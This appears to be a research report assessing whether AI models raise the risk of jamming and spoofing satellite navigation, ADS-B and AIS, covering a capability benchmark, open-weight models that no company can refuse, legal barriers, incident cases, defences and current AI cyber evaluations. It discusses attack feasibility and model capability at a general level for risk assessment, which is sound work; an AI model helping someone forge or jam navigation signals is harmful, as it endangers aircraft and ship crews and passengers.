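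RadioBench gives a rough idea of how much ability a user loses by downloading a model. With a DeepSeek model inside it, the purpose-built system succeeded on 77% of the standard tasks, compared with 80% for the best of the four models. Heinrichs and colleagues expect that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same design work as Fable 5, though they did not test it. On this evidence, controls on the strongest commercial models would not keep these abilities out of reach for long.

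A downloaded model would still have the weaknesses of a hosted one. Without the specialists' system, models hardly ever produced a decodable signal, regardless of who made them. But specialists can package their skill in software, as happened with GPS in 2015. If such software ran on a downloaded model, no AI company could refuse a user's requests.

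## Equipment, physical proximity and the risk of being caught

The third premise is that would-be attackers who gain the knowledge can also meet the other requirements. AI models can explain radio to anyone in the world at almost no cost, but someone who knows how to jam or forge a signal still needs a transmitter, a place within range of the target and the willingness to risk arrest.

### Why a radio attack is local

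A radio signal spreads out as it travels, and in open space its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter needs a hundred times the power to have the same effect ten times as far away. Satellite navigation, ADS-B and AIS signals also travel in roughly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block them. An attacker therefore has to be fairly near the target or have powerful equipment, and extra power does little for a target below the horizon. The Denver transmitter reached high-flying aircraft more than four times as far away as receivers on the ground because there was less in the way of the signal.

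Satellite navigation signals travel about 13,000 miles to reach a receiver, according to CommLawBlog (2013), a blog by American communications lawyers, so a small transmitter can drown them out, but only nearby. The Inside GNSS article *GNSS Jamming in the Name of Privacy* reports that the jammers drivers carry make satellite navigation unusable wherever their signal is stronger than the satellites'. Reports forged by radio are limited in the same way, since only receivers within range will pick up an invented ship or aircraft.

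A hacker can break into a company on another continent without leaving home, and can try the same program on thousands of others at little extra cost. A radio attacker who has disrupted one harbour must travel to the next one, or buy a second transmitter and find somebody to operate it. AI agents could run a thousand intrusion attempts at once, but that speed helps a radio attacker much less, because they can be in only one place at a time.

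Distance also affects who can punish the attacker. A hacker may live in a country that will not extradite them, while a private person with a transmitter usually has to use it where the target's own police can reach them. States can transmit from their own territory or from warships, with little risk from foreign police.

### Buying a jammer

Jammers are cheap and easy to find. AVweb's *GPS Jammer Fined $32,000* reports that the Newark driver used a type readily available online for $68 and up. In RNT Foundation's *Drug Gang Jammed GPS & Phones to Evade Police While Torturing Victims* (2017), Charles Curry of the British company Chronos Technology said he had found over a hundred websites selling such devices, most of them hosted in China. The FCC fined one company $34.9 million for marketing 285 jammer models in the United States. The company never answered the proposed fine, but it later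 appeared to bring its marketing into line with American law.

US federal law prohibits making, importing, marketing, selling or operating a jammer, according to the FCC's guidance, last updated in April 2020. Offenders risk large fines, seizure of the device and prison. The law has no exemption for homes, businesses or vehicles, and only federal agencies can obtain permission to use a jammer. Rosenworcel (2022), in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, gave nearly the same list of prohibited acts.

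Neither list mentions simply owning a jammer. Caleb Barlow, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CyberWire's *Cyber lessons from the frontlines* (2025), says that ownership is also illegal, which goes further than the FCC does. The difference matters little in practice, because it is hard to acquire a jammer without somebody breaking the law. The FCC warned in an advisory that anyone who orders one from abroad becomes its importer, according to TV Technology's *FCC Cracks Down on Jamming Devices* (2012). The advisory put the possible penalty at more than $100,000 per violation.

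The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 similarly keeps equipment that causes harmful interference off the market, which rules out jammers because they are designed to interfere. The directive does not cover equipment made solely for defence or public security, and national laws govern the use of jammers. In the United Kingdom, using equipment to interfere deliberately with radio communications is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

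These laws do much less to limit the supply of software-defined radios. Legislators can ban the sale of jammers, which have almost no lawful private use. But students, amateurs and engineers use software-defined radios every day, and sellers cannot tell which buyers intend harm. The law instead restricts what users transmit. In the United States, it forbids unlicensed transmission and wilful interference with licensed stations, whatever the equipment.

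### The Newark drivers

In August 2012, police stopped a driver at Newark's airport who was using a jammer to keep his employer from tracking the company's truck. The jammer also interfered with a ground station that improves GPS accuracy for aircraft near the airport. The station was still undergoing tests and entered full service the following month, according to *US man faces fine for disrupting airport satellite* (2013). The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, found no evidence of direct effects on equipment aboard aircraft. The case is good evidence that a careless person can disturb an airport system, but not that the driver endangered a flight.

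He had to surrender the jammer and lost his job. The FCC proposed a fine of $31,875, but CommLawBlog (2016) reports that the agency later settled for $2,360, payable in four instalments. He would owe the rest only if he broke the jammer rules again within three years.

Another driver was caught in much the same way. He admitted using a jammer near the same airport in a vehicle leased to his employer, according to Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case*. The FCC opened its investigation in 2018, years after the earlier case was in the news. He agreed to pay $5,000, and another $15,000 if he offends again within ten years.

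Neither driver needed to know anything about radio. They only had to buy a jammer and switch it on, and knowing a little more might have stopped them. A chatbot that warned drivers that jammers are illegal and can disturb a nearby airport would make this kind of interference rarer.

### Warsaw, December 2025

Security staff at Warsaw's Chopin Airport became suspicious of a 23-year-old Ukrainian man who spent hours in a café there on 26 December 2025. They found a radio jammer on him that, according to investigators, could also work on frequencies reserved for aviation. Polskie Radio's *Ukrainian detained at Warsaw airport charged with endangering aviation safety* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused him of using a jammer. *Co robił z zagłuszarką na Lotnisku Chopina?*, a later article on the conservative Polish news site Niezalezna.pl, reported that he was charged with *attempting* to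 endanger air traffic. The difference matters because an attempt does not require that he disrupted anything.

The man said his devices were legal, but prosecutors said his long statement left the most important questions unanswered. Niezalezna.pl raises the possibility that he was testing the airport's systems for a foreign intelligence service, but offers no proof. The RNT Foundation (2026) notes that the first reports did not mention whether he had a ticket.

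A court extended his detention several times, then decided in August 2026 that there were no longer grounds to hold him. Border guards detained him as he left custody on 22 August, judged him a threat to public security and handed him over to Ukraine the same day, with a ten-year ban from the Schengen area. Prosecutors have appealed against his release, and no court has convicted him.

Carrying a jammer into a café takes no technical skill. Building or modifying one does, but the public reports do not say whether the man did either. Guards noticed his behaviour, not a signal, so the case is evidence of the risk of being physically present at an airport. According to Niezalezna.pl, which cites the news site Onet, senior officers at first advised letting him go, and about five hours passed before the formal decision to detain him.

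### The British gang

In December 2017 a British court convicted nine men of crimes including drug and weapons smuggling, money laundering, abduction and torture. The gang had used GPS jamming, among other methods, to evade the police. The RNT Foundation writes that many websites offered a device nearly identical to the gang's.

These organised criminals had money and a strong motive, and could presumably have hired a specialist, but a finished product met their needs. They wanted to hide their own movements, and nothing in the foundation's account suggests they were interested in aircraft or ships.

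### How often investigators find the sender

Radio attacks are conspicuous because a signal that reaches the victim's receiver also reaches others nearby, which can help investigators locate the sender. The sender also has to keep transmitting for the disruption to last, which gives investigators more signal to trace.

The time investigators need to find a transmitter varies widely. They found the one at Denver within 33 hours but never found one at Dallas. At Newark, according to the National Academies, engineers noticed interruptions from November 2009 and traced them to vehicles on the nearby turnpike. Police did not stop the first driver until nearly three years later, though other drivers may have caused some of the earlier interruptions. In Florida, a commuter used a mobile phone jammer in his car for up to two years before agents seized it, and the FCC (2014) proposed a fine of $48,000.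 The phone company confirmed that the interference at its towers stopped as soon as the jammer was seized.

No authority appears to publish the share of interference sources it finds. The known cases make detection look more likely than it is, because solved cases lead to fines or trials, while unsolved ones may leave no public record. The FAA told GAO that it lacks tools to detect some kinds of interference as they happen, and blamed its budget. In 2017 the RNT Foundation knew of no systematic monitoring for GPS disruption in the United States, Britain or the rest of Europe. Airlines and researchers now watch aircraft broadcasts closely, so large disturbances are much harder to miss.

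The earlier product of probabilities leaves out the risk of arrest because that risk mainly affects how many people try and how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack carries a 20% chance of arrest and that arrest ends the attacker's career. The average number of attacks per person is then 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. With a 2% chance of arrest, it is 50. If AI lets the attacker work three times as fast, these averages stay the same, but the arrest comes sooner. Monitoring that raises the chance of arrest could therefore prevent many repeat attacks, however good AI becomes. A hacker beyond the reach of the police faces almost no such limit, so the number of attacks they carry out can rise almost in proportion to their speed.

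This calculation doesn't apply to someone who plans a single attack and expects to be caught. Only the difficulty of the attack, or someone noticing the preparations, would stop that person.

### Whether equipment or exposure holds people back

Barlow thinks equipment is no longer an obstacle. He says that people can order all the parts online or print them, and that detailed instructions are freely available. He is certain that GPS jammers will turn up in lower Manhattan within ten years, but he includes those used by truckers who want to avoid tracking. His prediction is therefore about jammers in general, not attacks on aircraft or ships.

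He is right about crude jamming. Anyone who can afford a cheap phone can afford a jammer, and the two Newark drivers had no difficulty getting one. He is only partly right about spoofing. General-purpose radios are affordable, but they can't spoof signals as sold, and reaching a distant target takes more than a cheap radio.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that having to be nearby, and risking being caught there, deters almost everyone except states and careless people. The record of known culprits fits this view fairly well. Cheap jammers have been on sale since at least 2009, when they were probably already disturbing the Newark station. If the price of equipment had been stopping people from attacking aircraft, some attackers should have appeared by now. The man in Warsaw may have been one, but nobody has established what he intended.

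The record would look the same if hardly anybody wanted to attack aircraft, so it cannot separate fear of arrest from lack of motive. It also cannot show how people would behave if they could do something more useful to them than crude jamming. Someone who sees no point in briefly disturbing receivers near a road might still be tempted to make a false ship appear on AIS if they could.

The need to be within range rules out nearly everyone who lives far away, but many people live or work near an airport or a harbour, and the dismissed airport worker in the earlier example might be one of them. They can get within range easily, so the main deterrent is the chance of being identified afterwards. That should strongly deter someone with a job and a family, but it does little to restrain a person who has not realised that a jammer affects anyone else, as the Newark drivers may not have.

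The third premise is therefore most nearly true for crude, short-range jamming, where people can easily get the equipment and a place to use it, and don't need AI. For spoofing, cheap radios have removed part of the equipment barrier and AI may remove part of the skill barrier, but the attacker must still be within range and risk being found. AI probably adds some people to those who could attempt an attack, but far fewer to those who will.

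### Attacks through computer networks

Aviation and shipping data also pass through ordinary computer networks, which an attacker can attack remotely. Ship-tracking websites that accept unauthenticated reports are a minor example. Air traffic control, airlines and airports depend on networks far more heavily, and aircraft electronics exchange a growing amount of data with ground systems.

In a July 2026 report, GAO describes attacks on aviation's computer systems by state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated hackers. Criminals seeking money almost never appear in the record of radio interference with aircraft. One reason may be that a gang can send ransom demands to many airports from anywhere in the world, while radio interference requires a transmitter within range of the aircraft.

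Many of the weaknesses GAO lists, such as outdated software, default passwords and poorly trained users, are familiar from other industries. By February 2026 the FAA had fully met three of its seven objectives for protecting its networks and partly met the other four. Only one of eight FAA systems GAO examined had a current security assessment, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a news site for people with US security clearances. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole agency, and GAO picked two of them from a list of systems the FAA already considered hard to sustain. An out-of-date assessment also doesn't show that an attacker could get in.

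GAO found that the FAA's processes for certifying aircraft and authorising ground systems did match all the practices it considered important for reducing these risks. There are no reports of a successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics, although GAO warns that growing connections between systems create more opportunities for one.

Intrusions into computer systems could cause more disruption than radio attacks. In January 2023 a contractor's mistake led to a corrupted file in the system that sends safety notices to pilots. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, this caused the first nationwide halt to departures since September 2001 and delayed nearly 10,000 flights, about 40 times as many as GAO counted in the Dallas incident. FDD argues that a deliberate intrusion could do as much damage or more, which may be true. But the contractor already had legitimate access, so the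 accident doesn't show how hard this would be for an outsider.

Software skill is also where AI has advanced furthest, and the RAND researchers think AI has already made hacking possible for novices. A hacker needs no transmitter, doesn't have to be near the target, and can try again after each failure. A hacker's risk of arrest also depends much more on their country of residence than a radio attacker's does. Hackers still have to get past the network's defenders, who may be using AI themselves.

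## What stands between a false signal and harm

A crash usually takes several errors, and a receiver accepting a false signal is only one. Pilots and ships' officers have other ways to find their position, and controllers or nearby crews may notice what they miss. Airlines lose GPS many thousands of times a year, yet no published official investigation appears to have attributed the loss of an airliner to interference. The usual result is delay, because the backups are slower. Controllers leave more space between aircraft and send them along older routes, as they did around Dallas in 2022.

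### The layers that protect aircraft

Ground radar measures an aircraft's direction and distance without using GPS. Most of the radars that controllers use depend on a reply from the aircraft's transponder, but the radar itself works out where the reply came from. A controller can therefore use radar to give headings to a lost crew. Radar doesn't reach far over oceans or behind mountains, and much of the American equipment is old. Claims Journal's *GAO Study IDs Critical Risks in Aging U.S. Air Traffic Control Systems* (2024) reports that GAO examined the 17 most critical ageing systems in American air traffic control, not all of them radars. Thirteen were more than 20 years old. The FAA did not expect to finish modernising any of them before 2030, and four had no completion date.

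Radio beacons on the ground give pilots a direction or a distance, and instrument landing systems send beams along the approach to a runway. Of the backups to satellite navigation, these are being reduced most directly. The FAA has been cutting its main network of direction beacons from about 900 to about 590. It aims to keep enough for an aircraft without GPS to reach a suitable airport within about 100 nautical miles. That is enough to land aircraft safely, but not to keep normal traffic moving. Tartu lost its airline flights for weeks because it had no approach that worked without satellites.

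Airliners also carry inertial systems, which measure acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. They receive no signal, so nobody can jam them. Their error typically grows by a mile or so every hour, so they can keep an aircraft roughly on its route but can't guide it to a runway in cloud. Many small aircraft don't have these systems. On some airliners, the navigation computer uses satellite positions to correct the inertial ones, so a false satellite position can make the backup wrong too.

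Crews can protect themselves by comparing instruments, switching off a suspect receiver and asking for help. These skills fade without practice, and GPS is so precise and convenient that many pilots rarely navigate any other way.

Controllers are often the last check, and they can talk to only a few aircraft at a time. In the North Sea event of November 2026, only seven aircraft needed help to land. If forty had needed help at once, controllers would have had to hold or divert many of them. The United States has been short of controllers for years, so it has less spare capacity to handle that many aircraft.

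The layers protect well only if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight without GPS crashes only if radar guidance, the ground beacons and the crew's judgement all fail, and that each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, one such flight in a million crashes. But if the beacon is already out of service and a tired crew at night errs one time in ten, one flight in a thousand crashes.

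### The New Mexico crash and other accidents

Late on 13 May 2026, an air ambulance left Roswell, New Mexico, for the mountain town of Ruidoso with two pilots and two flight nurses. Eight minutes later a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and needed a heading. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, summarises the preliminary accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

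At first the backups worked. Controllers gave headings, and the crew switched from a satellite-based approach to the airport's instrument landing system. About a minute after the pilot's message, a controller asked that the military stop jamming nearby. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one of those crews needed extra help identifying a ground beacon.

At about 12:08 a.m., 31 miles out, the crew said they could see Ruidoso and would continue by sight. Controllers cleared them to do so and then allowed the jamming to resume, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The aircraft hit a mountainside at about 9,950 feet, killing all four people aboard.

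Several other protections were missing that night. The airport's automated weather station was out of service, and pilots may not use either published instrument approach to that runway without a local pressure reading for their altimeters. The landing system was therefore a doubtful fallback, even though its beams did not depend on GPS. Darkness made the mountains hard to see, and a crew that chooses a visual approach is responsible for avoiding them. The pilots' briefing material had warned of both the jamming and the weather station outage.

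John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane". He is right that other safeguards are meant to prevent this, but that doesn't rule out jamming as a cause of the fatal medevac crash in New Mexico. Terrain warning systems also use satellite positions, so if the aircraft had one, the jamming may have disabled it after the crew had stopped navigating by GPS. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reports that investigators have linked the loss of GPS to the sequence of events but have not concluded that it caused the crash. They expect to finish in 2027.

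In August 2018, a passenger aircraft was descending through smoke towards an airport in the Idaho mountains while the military was testing GPS interference. A radar controller noticed that it was off course and heading for high ground, and intervened. IEEE Spectrum found the controller's account in NASA's confidential safety reporting system and published it in 2021. Such accounts are voluntary, and nobody investigates them the way they would an accident, but this one describes the kind of rescue that independent radar makes possible.

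Loss of GPS was also reported before an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, on 25 December 2024, but it is not the main explanation for the crash. Azerbaijan's transport ministry said that the aircraft lost GPS over Russia, including over Grozny, and that bad weather prevented it from landing on two attempts, according to Kun.uz's *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash* (2025). Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny* describes holes that iron-alloy fragments had made in a hydraulic pipe. Interference may have made landing at Grozny harder, but the damage to the hydraulics is a far more direct cause of the crash. By March 2026 the investigators had received the manufacturers' assessments, including those of the navigation equipment, and the inquiry was continuing, according to Report.az's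 *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026).

### The layers that protect ships

A ship's officer can measure the distance and direction of the coast by radar, compare them with the chart, check the water depth and look out of the window. Ships are also slow, so a crew in open water usually has time to notice that something is wrong. A crew in a narrow channel may not, because a ship at 15 knots covers about 460 metres a minute, which is more than the width of many channels.

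Charts have become a weaker check. On a paper chart, an officer had to work out the ship's position and mark it by hand, and could use landmarks to do so. An electronic chart normally plots the GPS position automatically, so a false position looks the same as a true one. In the 2013 yacht trial, the chart showed a straight track while the ship was turning. Officers can still plot radar distances on an electronic chart, but nothing forces them to. The United States finished withdrawing its traditional paper charts around the end of 2024, and Britain's chart office intends to follow, though not before 2030.

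Many coasts have also lost land-based radio navigation. The United States switched off Loran, a long-range system of ground transmitters, in 2010, and Britain ended its successor at the end of 2015. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* presents communications satellites and mobile phone masts as possible substitutes. Masts help only near the shore, and ships would need receivers that can use the satellite or mast signals.

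Other crews can also provide a check. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that interference affected seven ships approaching the Californian port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026, and that their crews complained by radio. Seven simultaneous complaints suggest interference, whereas one alone might come from a broken receiver. Goward heads the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation and the article argues for backups, but this inference doesn't depend on the case for them.

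There are fewer official findings on ship accidents than on aircraft accidents. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) uses the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* to introduce a Georgia Tech study of where spoofing affects ships. No investigating authority appears to have published a finding that jamming caused the grounding.

### GAO's findings on American aviation

On 21 September 2026, GAO reported on how well the FAA manages radio threats to aviation. The FAA had not completed a formal risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO selected (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*). Without these assessments, the FAA may know that a threat exists but not which system to protect first.

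The FAA also had no defined way to monitor all such threats as they happen, although GAO says tools for this exist. Real-time monitoring could warn the next crew before they flew into the area and let investigators start looking while the transmitter was still on, but it would not stop the signal.

GAO also found weak authentication in the text messages between pilots and controllers. Crews can check a strange message by voice, but voice radio has no authentication either. To pass that check, a forger would also have to sound convincing on the radio to pilots and controllers, who talk to each other all day.

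GAO also found that the FAA's work with other bodies fully met two of eight leading practices for collaboration and partly met the other six. The FAA had no procedures for sharing information with non-federal partners outside its formal groups. Much of the best public information on interference comes from airlines, universities and hobbyists' receivers, so this gap could delay warnings about interference that others have already detected.

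GAO made nine recommendations, including continuous monitoring and stronger authentication of text messages, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all on the FAA's behalf. However, GAO testified to Congress that 50 recommendations it had made to the FAA since 2020 were still open, although the agency had agreed with most of them.

### Authentication for satellite signals

Galileo began an operational authentication service on its free signal in July 2025. Ordinary signatures are too long to repeat often on a slow satellite signal, so Galileo uses a cheaper method:

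1. The satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, which it calculates from the data and a secret key.
2. Some seconds later it broadcasts the key, which it will not use again.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain that starts from a digitally signed value, then recalculates the tag and compares.

A forger must produce the tag for false data before the key becomes public. The receiver therefore needs a rough idea of the time from another source, since otherwise an old key might look like a fresh one.

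Galileo's authentication service covers the whole world, but it only benefits receivers that can read its authentication tags. Early users include the devices that record truck drivers' hours in the EU. Most airliner receivers were built to use GPS, so Galileo's check doesn't protect them. The tags also authenticate only the data in the message, not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. Someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them can therefore still mislead a receiver that relies on the tags alone.

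Chimera, the American scheme for GPS, is meant to protect the timing as well, by adding markers to the signal that a receiver can verify afterwards. The US Air Force launched an experimental satellite in August 2025 to test it and other ideas. No operational GPS satellite offered Chimera at that time, and many of those in orbit are too old to send the newer civil signal it needs.

Authentication does not prevent jamming. A receiver that accepts only authentic signals will reject a forgery, but if the forgery has drowned out the real satellite signals, the receiver cannot determine its position. This outage is still better than a deception, because a crew that knows it has lost GPS can turn to its backups, while a deceived crew may not check them. Protection from jamming comes from better antennas. Marata and colleagues give an outstanding rating to arrays of several antennas, which can filter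 out a signal by its direction, but these arrays add hardware and some are subject to export controls.

### Authentication for ships and aircraft

The planned successor to AIS, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), keeps the AIS position reports and adds channels with more capacity, where a ship could send a digital signature for what it has just broadcast. IMO has been preparing rules that would allow, but not require, ships to carry VDES in place of a plain AIS set, from 2028 at the earliest. For signatures to work as a check, countries would still have to agree on the keys, and officers would have to decide how to treat the many genuine ships that send no signature.

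ADS-B is further behind on authentication, because a standard digital signature is several times longer than a whole ADS-B message. Researchers have proposed splitting a signature over many messages or releasing keys late, as Galileo does. The latest version of the technical standard also leaves room for extra data in each transmission, which might one day be used for authentication. No authority requires any of this.

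Ground stations can check a reported position without any change to the aircraft. If an aircraft claims to be 60 kilometres from one station and 30 from another, its signal should reach the nearer station 100 microseconds earlier, the time a radio signal takes to travel the extra 30 kilometres. A forger transmitting from somewhere else will usually produce the wrong difference. Several stations have to hear the same message, so the method works best where receivers are dense. It protects controllers, but not a pilot who receives the forged message directly.

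### Detection with AI

The simplest use of AI is to classify interference. Marata and colleagues cite one neural network that was right about 99% of the time and another that averaged 95% over nine kinds of interference. They also warn that such systems do well mainly on interference similar to their training data, and an attacker can choose something new. They also describe using AI to locate jammers, which may matter more. Phones and vehicles can each measure the strength of the signals around them, and a model can combine the measurements to estimate a jammer's position. Locating jammers faster would raise attackers' risk of being caught.

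AI can also help identify who is transmitting. No two radios are exactly alike, and small imperfections in the hardware leave traces in everything it sends, whatever name the message carries. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, used these traces to recognise ships in the Istanbul Strait. A neural network learned to tell known ships apart from their recorded messages, and then scored each new message by how far it lay from the recordings. A single message carries little evidence, so the system kept a running total for each claimed identity:

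*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + log(*α* / *p*ₜ))

Here *p*ₜ is the share of genuine messages that look at least as unusual as message *t*, and *α* is a level fixed in advance. If *α* is 0.1, a message more unusual than 99% of genuine ones adds 2.3 to the total, and a typical one subtracts 1.6. The total for a genuine ship keeps falling back to zero, while the total for an unfamiliar sender climbs until it sets off an alarm.

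The researchers recorded traffic with one receiver over 13 days in September 2026. They tested the system on 35 known ships and 32 unknown ones at least ten days after it had learned the known ships' signals. Those signals had changed a little by then, and the original alarm threshold wrongly flagged 20.9% of the genuine test sequences, each 50 messages long. After the researchers reset the threshold using less than five hours of new traffic, the false alarm rate fell to 5.3%, and the system caught 88.8% of the sequences from unknown ships. It typically needed about 16 messages, which took between half a minute and three minutes.

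Those are good results for a single cheap receiver, but 5.3% is a lot in a busy strait. The table assumes 100 genuine ships in range, each tested every five minutes, or 1,200 tests an hour. The detection rates come from the study and are a best case, because the researchers read them off the test data.

| False alarm rate | Strangers' sequences caught | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 60 |
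| 2% | 74% | 24 |
| 1% | 64% | 12 |

If someone forges a ship's signal once a month, a port that responds to every alarm will investigate thousands of innocent ships for each forger. In practice the burden would be lighter, because some ships are much more likely than others to set off false alarms, and staff could check those once by eye. The system is better for checking a ship already under suspicion than for finding suspects.

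The researchers used ordinary ships that the system had not learned as the unfamiliar ships, and simulated impersonation by scoring one known ship's messages against another's identity. The system ranked these false claims as more suspicious than genuine ones about 99% of the time. The researchers did not test deliberate imitation of another ship's radio, which others have managed against similar systems. Like a digital signature, the method would also accept messages from a ship that lies about its own position or unknowingly repeats a false one.

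### Whether defences are keeping up

Attackers' tools for forging signals can improve as soon as new software is released, as happened when spoofing code appeared in 2015. Protection inside receivers improves only as fleets are re-equipped, and the FAA allowed nearly ten years for aircraft to be fitted with ADS-B. The tools are therefore probably improving faster than the receivers that have to reject forged signals.

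Some safeguards work however good the forgery is. Even a perfect false satellite signal has no effect on a radar, a landing beam or a sailor with binoculars, and AI that helps someone write a convincing message does not help them hide a coastline. The risk of an accident therefore depends less on the quality of the forgeries than on whether these independent checks remain available and people still know how to use them. That is mostly up to the defenders. Retiring beacons and paper charts saves money every year, while keeping them helps only when satellite navigation fails or is falsified.

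Some defences can also be put in place quickly. Airlines can retrain crews in months, and ground stations can run new detection software without changes to aircraft. Abdul Razak and colleagues' system took about 27 milliseconds per message on one ordinary processor thread, fast enough for one computer to monitor a strait. This kind of monitoring is probably the best prospect for narrowing the gap soon, if someone pays for it and acts on the alarms.

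American figures don't yet suggest that attacks are rapidly outpacing the defences. Walsh cites the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which counted four reported GPS disruptions in the continental United States in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Reports depend on how alert pilots are, so part of the rise may reflect greater awareness, and two years are too few to show that disruptions are now falling. Equipment is still slow to replace. Airliners commonly fly for 25 years or more, so one that enters service today without authentication could still accept signals from any sender around 2050 unless its owner pays to refit it.

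## How to rank these attacks among AI cyber evaluations

AI companies and a few government bodies test what new models can do to judge the risk they pose. These evaluations take skilled people and months of preparation, and most that cover attacks focus on breaking into computers. Whether evaluators should also test for attacks on ADS-B, AIS and satellite navigation depends on how much harm AI could add there and whether the results would change what anyone does.

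### What the tests cover now

Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model could run such an operation itself and develop new methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic placed it in Tier 1 but wrote that it was getting closer to Tier 2.

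The card's four capability tests all concern software flaws and exploits, the programs that use such flaws to take control of a computer. One test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and another uses 869 flaws from open-source programs, Chrome and the Linux operating system. In a third, the model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser. In the hardest, it gets 228 open-source projects and no hint of where a flaw might be. Anthropic switches the safeguards off for these tests to measure the underlying model.

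OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three categories of dangerous capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Radio attacks would presumably come under cybersecurity. The headline results in that category are about flaws in Linux and Firefox, and come from a specialised model announced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the newest one, Zero Energy, as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers, adds simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. It measures whether a model can maintain a plan over many steps and recover from its mistakes.

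None of these tests involves a transmitter or a receiver. Physical systems get a little more attention than radio. The AI Security Institute has used a range that simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs plant machinery, but the model attacks it through a network. Developers don't publish every test they run, so an unpublished radio test may exist.

The gap probably exists partly because software attacks are easier to test. A program can grade thousands of them automatically, for example by checking whether the model has retrieved a secret value that changes each time. A radio test needs a receiver, other hardware and a place where the signal won't interfere with anyone, and people have to maintain all of it.

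### How strong models are at software attacks

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience.

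The specialised GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while an earlier OpenAI model did so for 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rates the specialised model's cyber ability as Critical and offers the model only to approved customers.

Models now improve faster than evaluators can build tests for them. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two models solved the Zero Energy test on the first try, though experts had spent five months on it with help from the NCSC and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. The previous generation of models had failed every time. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98% of its attempts at the Firefox test, and Anthropic has dropped another benchmark because it had become too easy. Evaluators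 have to keep building harder software tests just to detect the next improvement, and a radio test would compete for the same people.

### How Google DeepMind chose what to test

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a method for making such choices. Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected from over 20 countries. They added records of major incidents and investigations of break-ins, then selected seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI.

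They then looked for the expensive stages of an attack. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days and how much money a colleague of middling skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 well-known attacks. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. Building the malicious software averaged about 36% of an attack's cost and researching the target 19%, while installing the software on the victim's system averaged only 3%. The researchers aimed their tests at the expensive stages, where AI could save attackers the most, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

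The seven types are:

- phishing, which tricks people with fake messages;
- malware;
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept communication between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database;
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in web pages;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

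None of these is a radio attack. The nearest example is KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi encryption made public in 2017, which the paper lists under man-in-the-middle attacks. As with ADS-B or AIS, an attacker had to be within range, but manufacturers could fix the weakness with a software update. Jamming has a similar purpose to denial of service, but the paper's examples of denial of service are all floods of internet traffic.

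The absence of radio from the list is weak evidence that the risk is small. People who investigate computer break-ins rarely have a reason to record a transmitter near an airport, so a search of their files would mostly miss radio attacks even if they were common. The 12,000 attempts are better evidence, because someone who asked Google's AI model for help forging an aircraft's messages could have appeared among them. But those records, like the disclosures from Microsoft and OpenAI, cover hackers the company already knew about.

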